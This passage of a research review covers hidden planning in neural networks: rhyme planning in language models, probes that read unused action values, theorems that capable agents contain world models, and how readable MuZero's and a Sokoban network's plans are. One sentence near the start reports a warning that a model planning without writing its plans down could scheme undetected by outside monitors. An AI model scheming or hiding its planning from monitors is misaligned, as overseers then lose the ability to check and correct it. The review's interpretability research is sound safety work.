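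The feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" largely through other features, including some that promote the article, rather than directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers boosted the feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect mostly disappeared. A similar task with "is" and "are" also gave positive results. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the verb depends on a number the model has yet to write. Smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog". A Spanish version with "el" and "la" worked less well.

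In all these tasks, the planned word comes almost immediately. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, because a model that chooses its rhyme early can build the second line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the last word of a line and the words leading up to it. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half of the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but the rhyme did not shape the rest of the line. When the researchers steered models towards a chosen word in prose, the steering affected both that word and the words leading up to it, and both effects grew with model size.

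Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for signs of the rhyme word at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They studied three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word after it. But in ordinary text, probes could not predict a word eight tokens ahead any better than a guess based on word frequencies.

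Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. When they did this at the line break, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes had worked there. Those models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. They seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word whenever they need it, without using the information at the line break.

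Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with individual rates ranging from 40% to 90%. The experiment also measured only whether the rhyme changed, so it does not show whether Gemma had settled on a particular word or whether the stored rhyme shaped the rest of the line, which Hanna and Ameisen would require. Gemma might carry a rhyme sound forward to the end of the line and still improvise everything before the last word.

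Researchers can also look for a language model's plans in its written reasoning, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Hanna and Ameisen (the latter of Anthropic) warn that a model that plans without writing its plans down could scheme without alerting outside monitors.

### Values that do not govern choices

Even a correct reading of a model's internal evaluation may not predict what the model does. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models acting as agents (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B). In one task, the agent has to find its way across a five-by-five grid. It sees only the four adjacent squares, though its earlier observations remain in the prompt. The agents often went back and forth between the same squares, and the smallest model reached the goal in only 12.6% of episodes.

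The researchers defined the value of each move by the length of the shortest path remaining after it, counting unseen squares as free. They trained a linear probe to read these values from the activations. Their published percentages imply that the probe identified the best move in about 98% of states or more, while the agents chose it in 41% to 64%. In 34% to 58% of states, the probe was right and the agent was wrong. In the second task, a simulated web shop, the researchers used 40 sampled continuations to estimate the value of clicking on a product. The probe identified the better product in 80% to 84% of cases, while the agents chose it in about half.

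Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the values of actions but do not reliably use them. The first claim is less certain than the second, because the researchers could also decode the map of the grid from the activations very accurately. On such a small grid, a probe might largely work out the values from the map by itself. The probe did well even where the agent had to take a detour, so it was not just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal. A better control would be an identical probe trained directly on the map.

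The steering experiments also leave it unclear whether the models use the values that the probe reads. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had small and inconsistent effects on the agent's choice. The researchers then learned a different direction from how activations normally change when action values differ. This direction worked more reliably, especially in later layers, and raised the larger Qwen model's average reward in the web shop from 0.358 to 0.452. Either the models represent values that have little effect on their choice of action, or the probe reads something that only correlates with what the models use. Under both explanations, someone who relied on the probe would mispredict the agent's move in at least a third of grid states, much as someone who read the winning line in Leela's forgotten puzzles would expect the wrong move.

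### What the positive cases share

Among agents trained from reward, the convincing evidence of planning all comes from DRCs playing Sokoban, with weaker evidence from the ResNet. These cases share four conditions: a network laid out like the board, rules that act locally, mistakes that have serious consequences, and enough rounds of computation to extend a route step by step. Bush and colleagues give the first two as reasons their agent was especially likely to learn to plan, and leave the role of architecture and environment to future work.

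Researchers have varied the amount of iterative computation available to a network more directly than other factors. The DRC(9,1) and the ResNet show that a network can use depth instead of extra ticks. But every network Bush and colleagues probed has at least nine rounds of convolution per action, so their results do not show how few would be enough. The natural next network to probe is the DRC(1,1), which has only one round.

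The evidence on memory layout is indirect. Guez and colleagues' LSTM, which has a flat memory, did worse than the DRC, but they evaluated only its behaviour. The foraging agent also has a flat memory, and the decoders recovered its position but no route. A network with a flat memory might still plan in a form that single-square probes would miss.

Mini PacMan only partly meets the condition that rules be local, because each ghost chases the agent using the A* search algorithm, so its next step can depend on distant parts of the maze. The decoded paths were shorter than in Sokoban and ran only forwards. However, the game also differs from Sokoban in its rewards and dangers, so the change could have several causes.

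None of these studies isolates the effect of irreversible mistakes. One test would be to train the same DRC on a version of Sokoban in which the agent can pull boxes as well as push them. The board, the network and the local rules would stay the same, but the agent could undo a bad push. If researchers using probes and edits then found much weaker plans, the risk of irreversible mistakes would be part of what makes a network learn to plan.

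## Proofs about what a capable policy must contain

The evidence so far comes from tests on particular trained networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about every agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, whatever its architecture or training. If an agent meets their conditions, one can recover an approximate transition model of its environment from its choices alone. They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because the policy will contain a model even if developers don't build one. How relevant the theorem is to hidden planners depends on what it means for a policy to "contain" a model.

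### Agents that accept many goals

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent observes the whole state and can reach any state from any other. It receives a goal instead of a reward, and its policy maps the goal and the history so far to a single action.

The simplest goals name some states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal lists several simple goals in order, and its *depth* is the number of goals it lists. A composite goal is met by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

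The agent does not have to be perfect. For every composite goal ψ of depth at most *n*, its policy π must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

This is the regret condition, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

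Let *p* be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The theorem states that for *n* > 1 the agent's policy determines an estimate of *p* whose error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

The error in the recovered model shrinks as the agent gets better or handles deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate yields an accurate model if the condition holds for deep enough goals.

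### Recovering one probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose one square in a maze is icy. An agent that tries to move right from it reaches the next square with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is. An inspector who does not know this number gives the agent a composite goal with two alternatives:

- Go up first, then try the icy square ten times and succeed at most *k* times.
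- Go down first, then try the icy square ten times and succeed more than *k* times.

The first action only declares which bet the agent is taking. After that, the agent cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so the binomial distribution gives its best chance of winning each bet.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Down |
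| 6 | 35% | 65% | Down |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Up |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Up |

The inspector raises *k* from 0 and watches only the first action. A perfect agent switches from down to up at *k* = 7, so the inspector estimates the probability as 7/10. This estimate is exact because the true probability, 0.7, is a multiple of one tenth. In general, with ten attempts, a perfect agent's switch gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability.

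If δ is 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet as long as its chance is at least half that of the better one. It can then choose either bet at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, but not at 5 or 8, where one bet has a 15% chance and the other 85%. The switch must come at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt counts for two (reaching the icy square and then getting a certain result) and the opening action counts for one. With these values, the theorem's bound on the error is about 0.2.

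The bound is weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. Suppose an action causes an accident 1% of the time, and the inspector offers bets on 100 attempts. The chance of no accident is 37%, and the chance of at least one is 63%. An agent with δ = 0.5 may bet on no accident, since 37 is more than half of 63, and the inspector would then estimate the probability of an accident as zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may never have to learn such transitions, and these may be the ones an inspector most wants to know about.

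The researchers also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the regret condition. However, the agents were model-based and chose each action using a transition model they had estimated from experience. The experiment therefore tests how well the method recovers a model, not whether model-free training produces one.

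### Agents with only immediate goals

A companion theorem covers *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the state right after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limits on any single transition probability. This is because the choices alone can never rule out that every action has the same effect, in which case any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were.

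With deeper goals, the agent's first action declares a bet on whether some later event will happen, so the agent must compare the chance that it will with the chance that it won't. A myopic agent's first action itself produces the outcome. If the agent moves right when asked to reach the next square, the inspector learns that moving right is at least as likely to work as any other action. A myopic agent's choices therefore rank its actions, but they don't reveal the probabilities, which could be 70% and 10%, or 2% and 1%.

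### Weaker conditions

The original theorem applies only to agents that never randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided δ is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of winning, and its choices would reveal nothing.

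Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Each goal in the icy-square example has 1,024 alternative sequences, one for every possible order of successes and failures, but two sequences are sufficient. For example, the agent might choose between several successes in a row and a single failure. The chance of three successes is 34%, the chance of four is 24% and the chance of one failure is 30%, so a perfect agent prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. Both choices are consistent only with a success probability between about 0.68 and 0.72. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this kind in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the original bound.

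Cifuentes's extension to partly hidden environments holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. He notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead assume that the environment resets between episodes, which lets an inspector recreate a situation and query the agent again. They recover a model that predicts observations.

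*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to a claim about an agent's internals. It proves that if an agent does well on average at a suitable range of bets about the results of actions, its memory must distinguish between situations that call for different bets, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not address. But the bets are themselves predictions, so it is less surprising that success at them requires predictive memory.

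### Holding a model without planning

The original paper is titled *General agents need world models* (2025) in the conference proceedings. "Contain" describes the result better than "need", because Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could meet the regret condition with an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history. The inspector would recover the same transition probabilities from this table as from an agent that simulated every attempt.

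The lookup table for the maze with two corridors shows that "contain" can have a very weak meaning. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover models from an agent's stored values instead of its choices. Their method, P-learning, searches for the transition model that makes those values satisfy the Bellman equation. If the environment has finitely many states and no randomness, this can be as simple as finding the next state whose discounted value, added to the reward for the step, equals the value of the action.

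In the maze, going right at the fork has a stored value of 7. The first square of the right corridor has a value of 8, and the step there has a reward of −1, so moving to that square is worth 7. No other square gives this total, so the inspector can conclude that "right" leads there. The stored value for "left" is 2, which matches only the first square of the left corridor. Anyone who has the whole table and knows the rewards can reconstruct the map of the maze this way. The agent therefore contains a model in the sense of these theorems, but it does not look ahead. It keeps walking into a newly built wall because it chooses by comparing two stored numbers.

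Cifuentes also points out that the goals in the original proof have no time limit. After the first action, the agent can wander at random until it happens to try the icy square ten times, and still have as good a chance of winning as any other policy. The goals test whether the agent can tell which of two events is more likely, but don't require it to find a route. He suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

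The theorems also don't show where to look for the model. Richens and colleagues argue that any sufficiently general agent must encode a model in its activations, because its policy is a function of them. But the network computes new activations for every goal, and those for a single bet need only contain the answer to that bet. The full set of probabilities might appear only when someone combines the answers to many bets, in which case a probe trained on individual runs could miss it.

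The forum post *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* treats having an internal world model and a search process as a property of an agent's structure rather than its behaviour. When the post appeared, nobody had proved that selecting for good behaviour produces this structure, and its author offered $5,000 for a proof. Richens and colleagues prove part of the world-model claim, in that an inspector can extract the information from the agent. They do not prove that the agent contains a search process, so their result does not establish that capable agents must plan.

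### Do the theorems cover the Sokoban network?

The DRC does not meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues. It learned to pursue one objective, and an inspector cannot offer it a choice between two bets. Its targets vary from level to level and could be called goals, but they only specify which squares the boxes must reach, and never require the agent to predict what a push will do. Sokoban also breaks the assumption that every state can lead to every other, because the agent cannot move a box out of a corner. Resets like those that Goyal and Yadav assume might solve this problem, but their theorem still requires an agent that is optimal on a rich class of goals.

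Letcher and colleagues' result comes closer, because a single reward function can be enough to determine the model. In a finite environment without randomness, almost any reward function gives every state a distinct total reward, so the matching works. When transitions are random, guaranteeing a unique model generally requires as many goals as there are states. Their experiments needed fewer goals than that. In FourRooms, a small grid world, they recovered an almost perfect model from agents trained on one goal when moves were reliable, four when wind disturbed the moves, and 20 when the agent could teleport.

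However, "almost any" excludes some common reward functions. If the only reward is for reaching an exit, the best value of a state is $\gamma^d$, where *d* is the distance to the exit and γ is the discount factor. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so an inspector cannot tell from the values which one an action leads to. Sokoban has the same problem because many positions have the same number of boxes left to place and the same number of steps to go. The DRC also estimates a value only for its present position, not for each action. These theorems therefore would not have predicted the partial transition model that Taufeeque and colleagues found in its weights.

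### What a network of fixed depth cannot do

Even a perfect transition model would not make the DRC a perfect planner. Deciding whether a Sokoban position has a solution is PSPACE-complete. Culberson proved this by constructing positions that simulate a computer with limited memory. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* gives another proof, which holds even if the board has no immovable blocks. Both results assume that boards can grow without limit, and both concern the hardest positions.

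If a convolutional network with fixed layers and weights could always tell in a single pass whether a position has a solution, on boards of every size, then P would equal PSPACE. Deciding whether a position has a solution is PSPACE-complete, and the pass would take only polynomial time because the work in each layer grows in proportion to the number of squares. Most theorists believe that P and PSPACE are different, but nobody has proved it.

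A second argument avoids that unproved assumption because the number of layers is fixed. One can find the network's output by computing each activation when it is needed and then discarding it. With a fixed number of layers, and numbers whose length in digits grows at most logarithmically with the board's size, the memory this takes also grows only logarithmically. PSPACE-completeness means that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into Sokoban positions, but the usual definition requires only that the translation take polynomial time. If the translation also needs only logarithmic memory, the space hierarchy theorem implies that logarithmic memory is not enough to classify every position correctly. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* builds its boards from a few standard pieces, so its translation probably meets this condition. In that case the network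 must misclassify infinitely many positions, because a finite list of corrections could fix any finite number of errors. The same argument applies to a transformer that keeps its weights and number of layers as the board grows, since the contributions from all the squares can be added up one at a time.

These arguments concern judging a position in one pass. Choosing the next move might be easier, and an agent runs its network again at every step. The earlier result about learned policies covers that case by showing that, unless NP equals PSPACE, no policy guaranteed to finish in a polynomial number of steps can solve every puzzle. A recurrent network can also take more thinking steps on larger boards, so its depth is not fixed. The DRC's memory also grows with the board, so the memory argument does not apply to it. But if P and PSPACE differ, the number of ticks a perfect recurrent planner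 needs must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the board.

These results do not rule out bounded or approximate planning. An eight-by-eight board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough network could in principle judge all of them correctly. A network could also solve 99% of randomly generated levels despite worst-case hardness, because the proofs use elaborate positions that a random generator is very unlikely to produce. Even on boards of unlimited size, a fixed network could find every solution of at most ten moves, since there are finitely many such move sequences and each affects only squares near the agent.

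The measured limits are much tighter than those complexity theory imposes. The DRC's long plans faded because of how training had set its weights, and Taufeeque and colleagues could lengthen them without adding layers.

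## Experiments on how readable explicit and hidden plans are

Probes can read part of the DRC's plan, but only because researchers guessed correctly what kind of information the network stores at each square. An explicit planner such as MuZero seems not to need this guess, since its program keeps a list of the moves it is evaluating. One experiment tested this advantage directly by comparing how well researchers could predict several agents. Other studies have examined what MuZero's learned model represents and how much its choices depend on searching that model.

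### Predicting four agents

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each and then tried to predict their behaviour. MuZero and Thinker were the explicit planners, and a DRC(3,3) was the hidden planner. The researchers classed the fourth agent, IMPALA, as non-planning. It was a convolutional network without memory that learned by a standard model-free method.

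For each agent, they trained separate networks, the predictors, on two tasks. In action prediction, the predictor had to name the agent's next five moves, and an answer counted only if all five were right. In event prediction, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which changed nothing in the game, and the predictor had to judge whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps. Every predictor received the current board and the agent's current move. Some also received part of the computation behind that move:

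| Agent | Extra information for the predictor |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The line that its search visited most often, with the predicted boards and rewards |
| Thinker | All the lines it simulated, with a summary of its search tree |
| DRC(3,3) | The hidden states at every tick |
| IMPALA | The output of the last convolutional layer |

Trained on 50,000 recorded steps, the predictor for MuZero predicted all five moves correctly in 40% of cases without the plan and 87% with it. If errors on different moves were independent, accuracy per move would be about 83% without the plan and 97% with it. The plan can't perfectly predict MuZero's moves, because MuZero searches again at every step and the new search may favour a different line. Thinker's plans improved move prediction about as much as MuZero's, and both agents' plans also improved event prediction.

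The activations of the DRC and IMPALA helped moderately in predicting actions and not at all in predicting events. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may have helped with actions because they contain plans, or just because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. IMPALA's activations give some support to the second explanation, but only if IMPALA doesn't plan. The researchers classed it as a non-planning agent because of its training method and because such agents are usually weak at planning tasks. Bush and colleagues later found preliminary signs of plans in another convolutional network without memory.

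To explain the event prediction results, the researchers suggest that the DRC and IMPALA ignore the blue square because it does not affect reward, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the DRC. The predictor already had the blue square's location, so it only needed to determine whether the agent would soon step there. Bush and colleagues' probes read similar information from a DRC.

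The predictor's design may have hidden this information. The predictor compressed the board and the DRC's activations separately into short vectors before combining them, which makes it hard to look up the activations at a particular square. The five-step limit may also have mattered, because the DRC's map of future moves contains only rough information about timing. This DRC had also trained for a tenth as long as the one that Bush and colleagues probed, so its plans may have been less developed. The experiment is good evidence that a general-purpose predictor learns more from an explicit plan than from raw activations, but much weaker evidence about how much a hidden plan contains.

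Later work on the DRC suggests that hidden plans may be easier to read than they first appeared. Bush and colleagues read them with probes, and Taufeeque and colleagues identified channels in the weights that can be read without training a probe. The scores from this work cannot be compared with the 87% for MuZero, because they measure predictions about squares rather than complete sequences of five moves. Bush and colleagues had little success decoding the agent's next moves in order, so the DRC's plan may be easy to read as a map but hard to read as a list of actions.

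### Running the agent in a simulation

An inspector can also predict what an agent will do without reading its activations. Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model alongside the DRC and IMPALA agents, but the agents did not use it to choose their actions. The researchers ran each agent inside this model for five steps and gave the resulting boards and moves to the predictor. One run was enough because the model was deterministic and the agents always took their most probable action.

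With an accurate model, simulating the agent predicted both actions and events even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. This is unsurprising because a perfect simulation of a deterministic agent produces its future, even if the agent is a lookup table. Simulation can therefore predict what an agent will do without explaining why. It also requires a model that predicts everything the agent observes, which Chung and colleagues note may be impractical for a car that drives by camera.

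They then made the world models worse in three ways. In the first, they shrank the model, which led it to predict that the agent could push a box through a wall. In the second, they randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with standing still, which a deterministic model cannot predict. In the third, they displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position.

Action prediction generally suffered less with the explicit planners' plans than with simulations of the other two agents. The researchers think this is because a plan can still guide an agent when the predicted boards are wrong, whereas an agent in a faulty simulation encounters boards unlike those in its training and may behave strangely. Another, simpler reason may be that an explicit planner chooses its moves with the same faulty model that produced the plan, so a plan that would fail can still correctly predict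 what the agent will try.

Neither method was consistently better for events. A plan that has the right moves does not help much if the predicted board leaves out the blue square, as the small model's did. The evidence from these settings is also weaker than in the main experiment, because the researchers trained only one agent of each kind per setting instead of three, and all four kinds played badly when the display was unreliable.

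### A model that only has to predict value

The version of MuZero in this comparison differed from the original in an important way. Chung and colleagues gave it Thinker's world model and trained that model to predict the whole board, including features that do not affect reward. The original MuZero learns without that requirement. Its training runs the model for *K* steps along a recorded sequence of actions and reduces a sum of prediction errors:

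$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\,p_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},\,v_t^k)\right]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(u_{t+k},\,r_t^k)$$

The first term compares the predicted policy *p* with the policy π produced by the search. The second compares the predicted value *v* with an estimate *z* of the return, based on what happened later. The third compares the predicted reward *r* with the actual reward *u*. No term compares a hidden state with the board or the screen.

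The theory behind this approach is called *value equivalence*. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the Bellman update, which applies the Bellman equation once. For a policy π and a value function *v*, the update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\right]$$

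Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in that set. The models may otherwise have little in common.

Suppose the right-hand corridor of the maze has a carpet that the agent will muddy on its way to the exit. If the mud has no effect on reward, a model without the carpet gives the same updates as a model with it. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents it as an advantage that the model can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. But an inspector may want to know about the muddy carpet precisely because the reward function doesn't account for it.

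Whether a model meets the definition also depends on which policies it has to be correct for. If those policies all turn right at the fork, the model can be wrong about everything in the left-hand corridor and still meet the definition, but an agent could not safely use it to compare the two routes.

These ideas date from 2020 and 2021, but the basic description of MuZero has not changed. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe its model as predicting what planning requires instead of reconstructing observations. A line in MuZero's search tree lists its moves, so the results for action prediction might well apply to the original design. The results for events are less likely to apply, unless the inspector can work out the future boards from the moves and the game's rules.

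### What MuZero's hidden states contain

Value equivalence allows a model to discard much of the environment, but training may still produce a model that represents it. An early study, *Visualizing MuZero Models* by de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), examined small MuZero agents on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car's position and velocity fully describe the situation. The researchers gave the agents hidden states of only four numbers and plotted these states in three dimensions.

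The plots reproduced much of the layout of positions and velocities, although the model was never trained to represent either. Some regions were stretched or compressed, and situations with similar values lay close together. In this task, the car can move quickly only between situations of similar value, so the model had learned something about how the environment works as well as how much reward to expect.

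De Vries and colleagues also compared two ways of computing hidden states. One encoded each real observation as it arrived, and the other encoded only the first and predicted the later states with the dynamics function. For the same sequence of actions, the two methods produced paths through different regions of the hidden space. A probe trained on encodings of real observations might therefore be inaccurate on the predicted states in a search tree, which are the states someone would need to interpret to understand a plan.

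The agents still solved the task when they saw only every tenth observation and relied on their models in between, so the imagined states were not necessarily wrong. The model apparently used two different codes that both supported good predictions.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, made the search tree visible by training MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In nine-by-nine Go and Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry by the 20th. In three Atari games the errors grew faster, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, the decoder often lost the ball even when the hidden state came directly from the real image.

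MuZero's hidden state may still track the missing ball, in a form that the decoder did not learn to draw. A ball covers very few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out and still have a low average error, even if the ball matters a great deal to the agent's choice.

Guei and colleagues also drew part of a Gomoku search tree. The decoder produced clear images of legal positions and blurry images of impossible ones, such as those where a stone was placed on an occupied point or White won after Black had already won. The value estimates still stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of a game. MuZero can apparently choose good moves even when its tree contains impossible sequences, partly because its search averages many estimates and some of their errors cancel out.

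This averaging has limits. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but once searches reached thousands of simulations, play got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. A bigger tree gives an inspector more to examine, but in those two games the extra lines seem to have made the agent's choices worse.

The decoder had little effect on playing strength. The Go and Gomoku agents were slightly stronger than versions without one, and the results in Atari were mixed. However, training with a decoder encourages hidden states that a decoder can draw. The study therefore supports the claim that developers can make MuZero more readable with little effect on its play. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary MuZero is already readable.

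### Moves the agent would not make

To understand why an agent chose one move, an inspector often wants to know what it predicted for the others. MuZero's dynamics function accepts any move, so the inspector can always get a prediction. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate these predictions are. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. For many action sequences, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment would actually give.

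Errors were close to zero over very short sequences and grew with length. They grew even for the agents' own policies, which had supplied the training data, so the models were not fully value equivalent even in the easiest case. When the researchers ranked all possible sequences of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to take them, the errors tended to be larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

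In a further test, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so the search treated all moves as equally promising. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play simulated in the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. In Cart Pole the search still worked to some extent, though much less well than with a perfect model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

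Restoring the policy's guidance helped partly because it kept the search on sequences of moves that the model predicted more accurately. MuZero's values are therefore most reliable for the moves it already favours. If its tree shows a value of 2 for the left-hand corridor, the corridor could be worth 2, or the agent could have gone there too rarely for its model to estimate the value accurately.

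These findings concern the original MuZero and a few fairly simple tasks. Later versions add training terms that may change the results. One of them, EfficientZero, also learns to predict its own next hidden state, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This directly targets the mismatch between encoded and imagined states that de Vries et al. found. He et al. warn against applying their conclusions to models with such additions.

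### Models that reconstruct observations

Dreamer, another family of agents, learns a world model by predicting observations. An inspector can turn its imagined futures into images and look for the carpet or the blue square. This makes the model more readable than one trained only on reward, value and policy, but the images can still leave out small objects, as happened in the decoded Atari games.

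Dreamer trains its policy on imagined experience generated by its world model. When it acts, the policy chooses directly, without searching the model as MuZero does. A readable world model therefore doesn't guarantee a readable plan, because the agent may not have made one. An inspector can run the policy inside the model to predict the agent's behaviour, much as Chung and colleagues did with the DRC, but the policy didn't necessarily use that prediction to choose its move.

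Reconstruction can also be combined with decision-time search. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) added an observation-prediction term to MuZero's training in five tasks. Early learning was faster in most of them, and the model became somewhat more accurate, but final performance was mostly similar. This agrees with the later results from Go, Gomoku and Atari. Developers may not have to accept a weaker agent to get a model they can inspect, at least in environments as simple as these.

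### How much the choice depends on the search

A readable search tree explains a decision only if the search influenced it. The study by Hamrick and colleagues mainly examined what search contributes to MuZero. In one comparison, agents used search throughout training but chose their moves from the policy network alone during evaluation. The last column below gives their performance on a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

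| Task | With search | Policy network alone | Share of full performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6% |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 94.8% |
| Humanoid (standing) | 788 | 692 | 87.7% |
| Hero (Atari) | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3% |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5% |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8% |
| Sokoban, levels solved | 97% | 85% | 88.1% |
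| Nine-by-nine Go, games won | 72% | 40% | 55.5% |

The median share was 90.3%. In most of these tasks, search therefore helped mainly during training, by giving the policy network better targets and experience to learn from. After training, the network could usually achieve most of the performance without search. Go and Acrobot were clear exceptions.

An average score can hide the cases in which search matters most. In Sokoban, the policy network alone kept 88.1% of the full score but failed on about 15% of levels, compared with 3% with search. Failures are often what an inspector most wants to predict. However, some of the extra failures may come from unlucky samples, because the agents without search sampled moves from the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable move.

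How much search helps also varies between studies. In all three of He and colleagues' tasks, MuZero played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. They note that the improvement may not come from the learned model, because the search also uses the value network. When they replaced the value network's estimates with simulated play in Breakout, searching the model no longer beat the policy network. So even where search improves the agent's choices, the model's predictions of the future may not be the main reason.

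The policy network also influences MuZero during the search, through the rule that selects which moves to simulate. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 95% to the right-hand corridor and 5% to the left-hand one, and the search estimates that the two are equally valuable. After 50 simulations, about 48 visits will have gone to the right. MuZero chooses moves by visit count, so it will almost certainly turn right because of the network's initial probabilities rather than anything the search found.

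Hamrick and colleagues showed how much MuZero relies on this preference by switching it to breadth-first search, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy network and picked the move with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, where five simulations are enough to try each possible move once, choosing the move with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy network without search. The value network was apparently unreliable for positions the agent would normally avoid.

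Someone who read only the values in such a tree would therefore often expect the wrong move. Explaining the agent's choice would also require explaining the policy network's preference, and that network might itself look ahead, as Leela's does on some puzzles. Hamrick and colleagues' Sokoban agent could also contain a hidden planner in its dynamics function, because they built that function from a DRC with three layers and one tick. They did not test whether it plans.

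The search trees in later versions of MuZero may reveal even less. He and colleagues cite a version with an improved search procedure that plays Go well with only two or four simulations per search. A tree that small can show a few of the moves under consideration, but the networks must mostly determine which moves deserve attention.

An inspector could record the policy network's preferred move before each search and compare it with the move the agent makes. If the moves differ, the search tree should show which predicted values caused the change. If they match, the inspector would have to look for the reason in the network's activations, as researchers did with the DRC.

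## Whether the architecture shows how transparent an agent is

An agent's architecture may reveal little about its transparency, meaning how far an inspector can find out, before the agent acts, what it will do and why. Researchers have read much of the DRC's plan from its activations, even though it has no separate world model. MuZero does have a separate world model, but the reason for a move can be missing from its search tree.

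Some researchers hold that a separate world model gives inspectors a known place to look for planning. Others reply that an architecture's label misleads, because training can put planning anywhere in a network. A third view is that architectures differ only in how much work an inspection takes and how much it reveals.

### A known place to look

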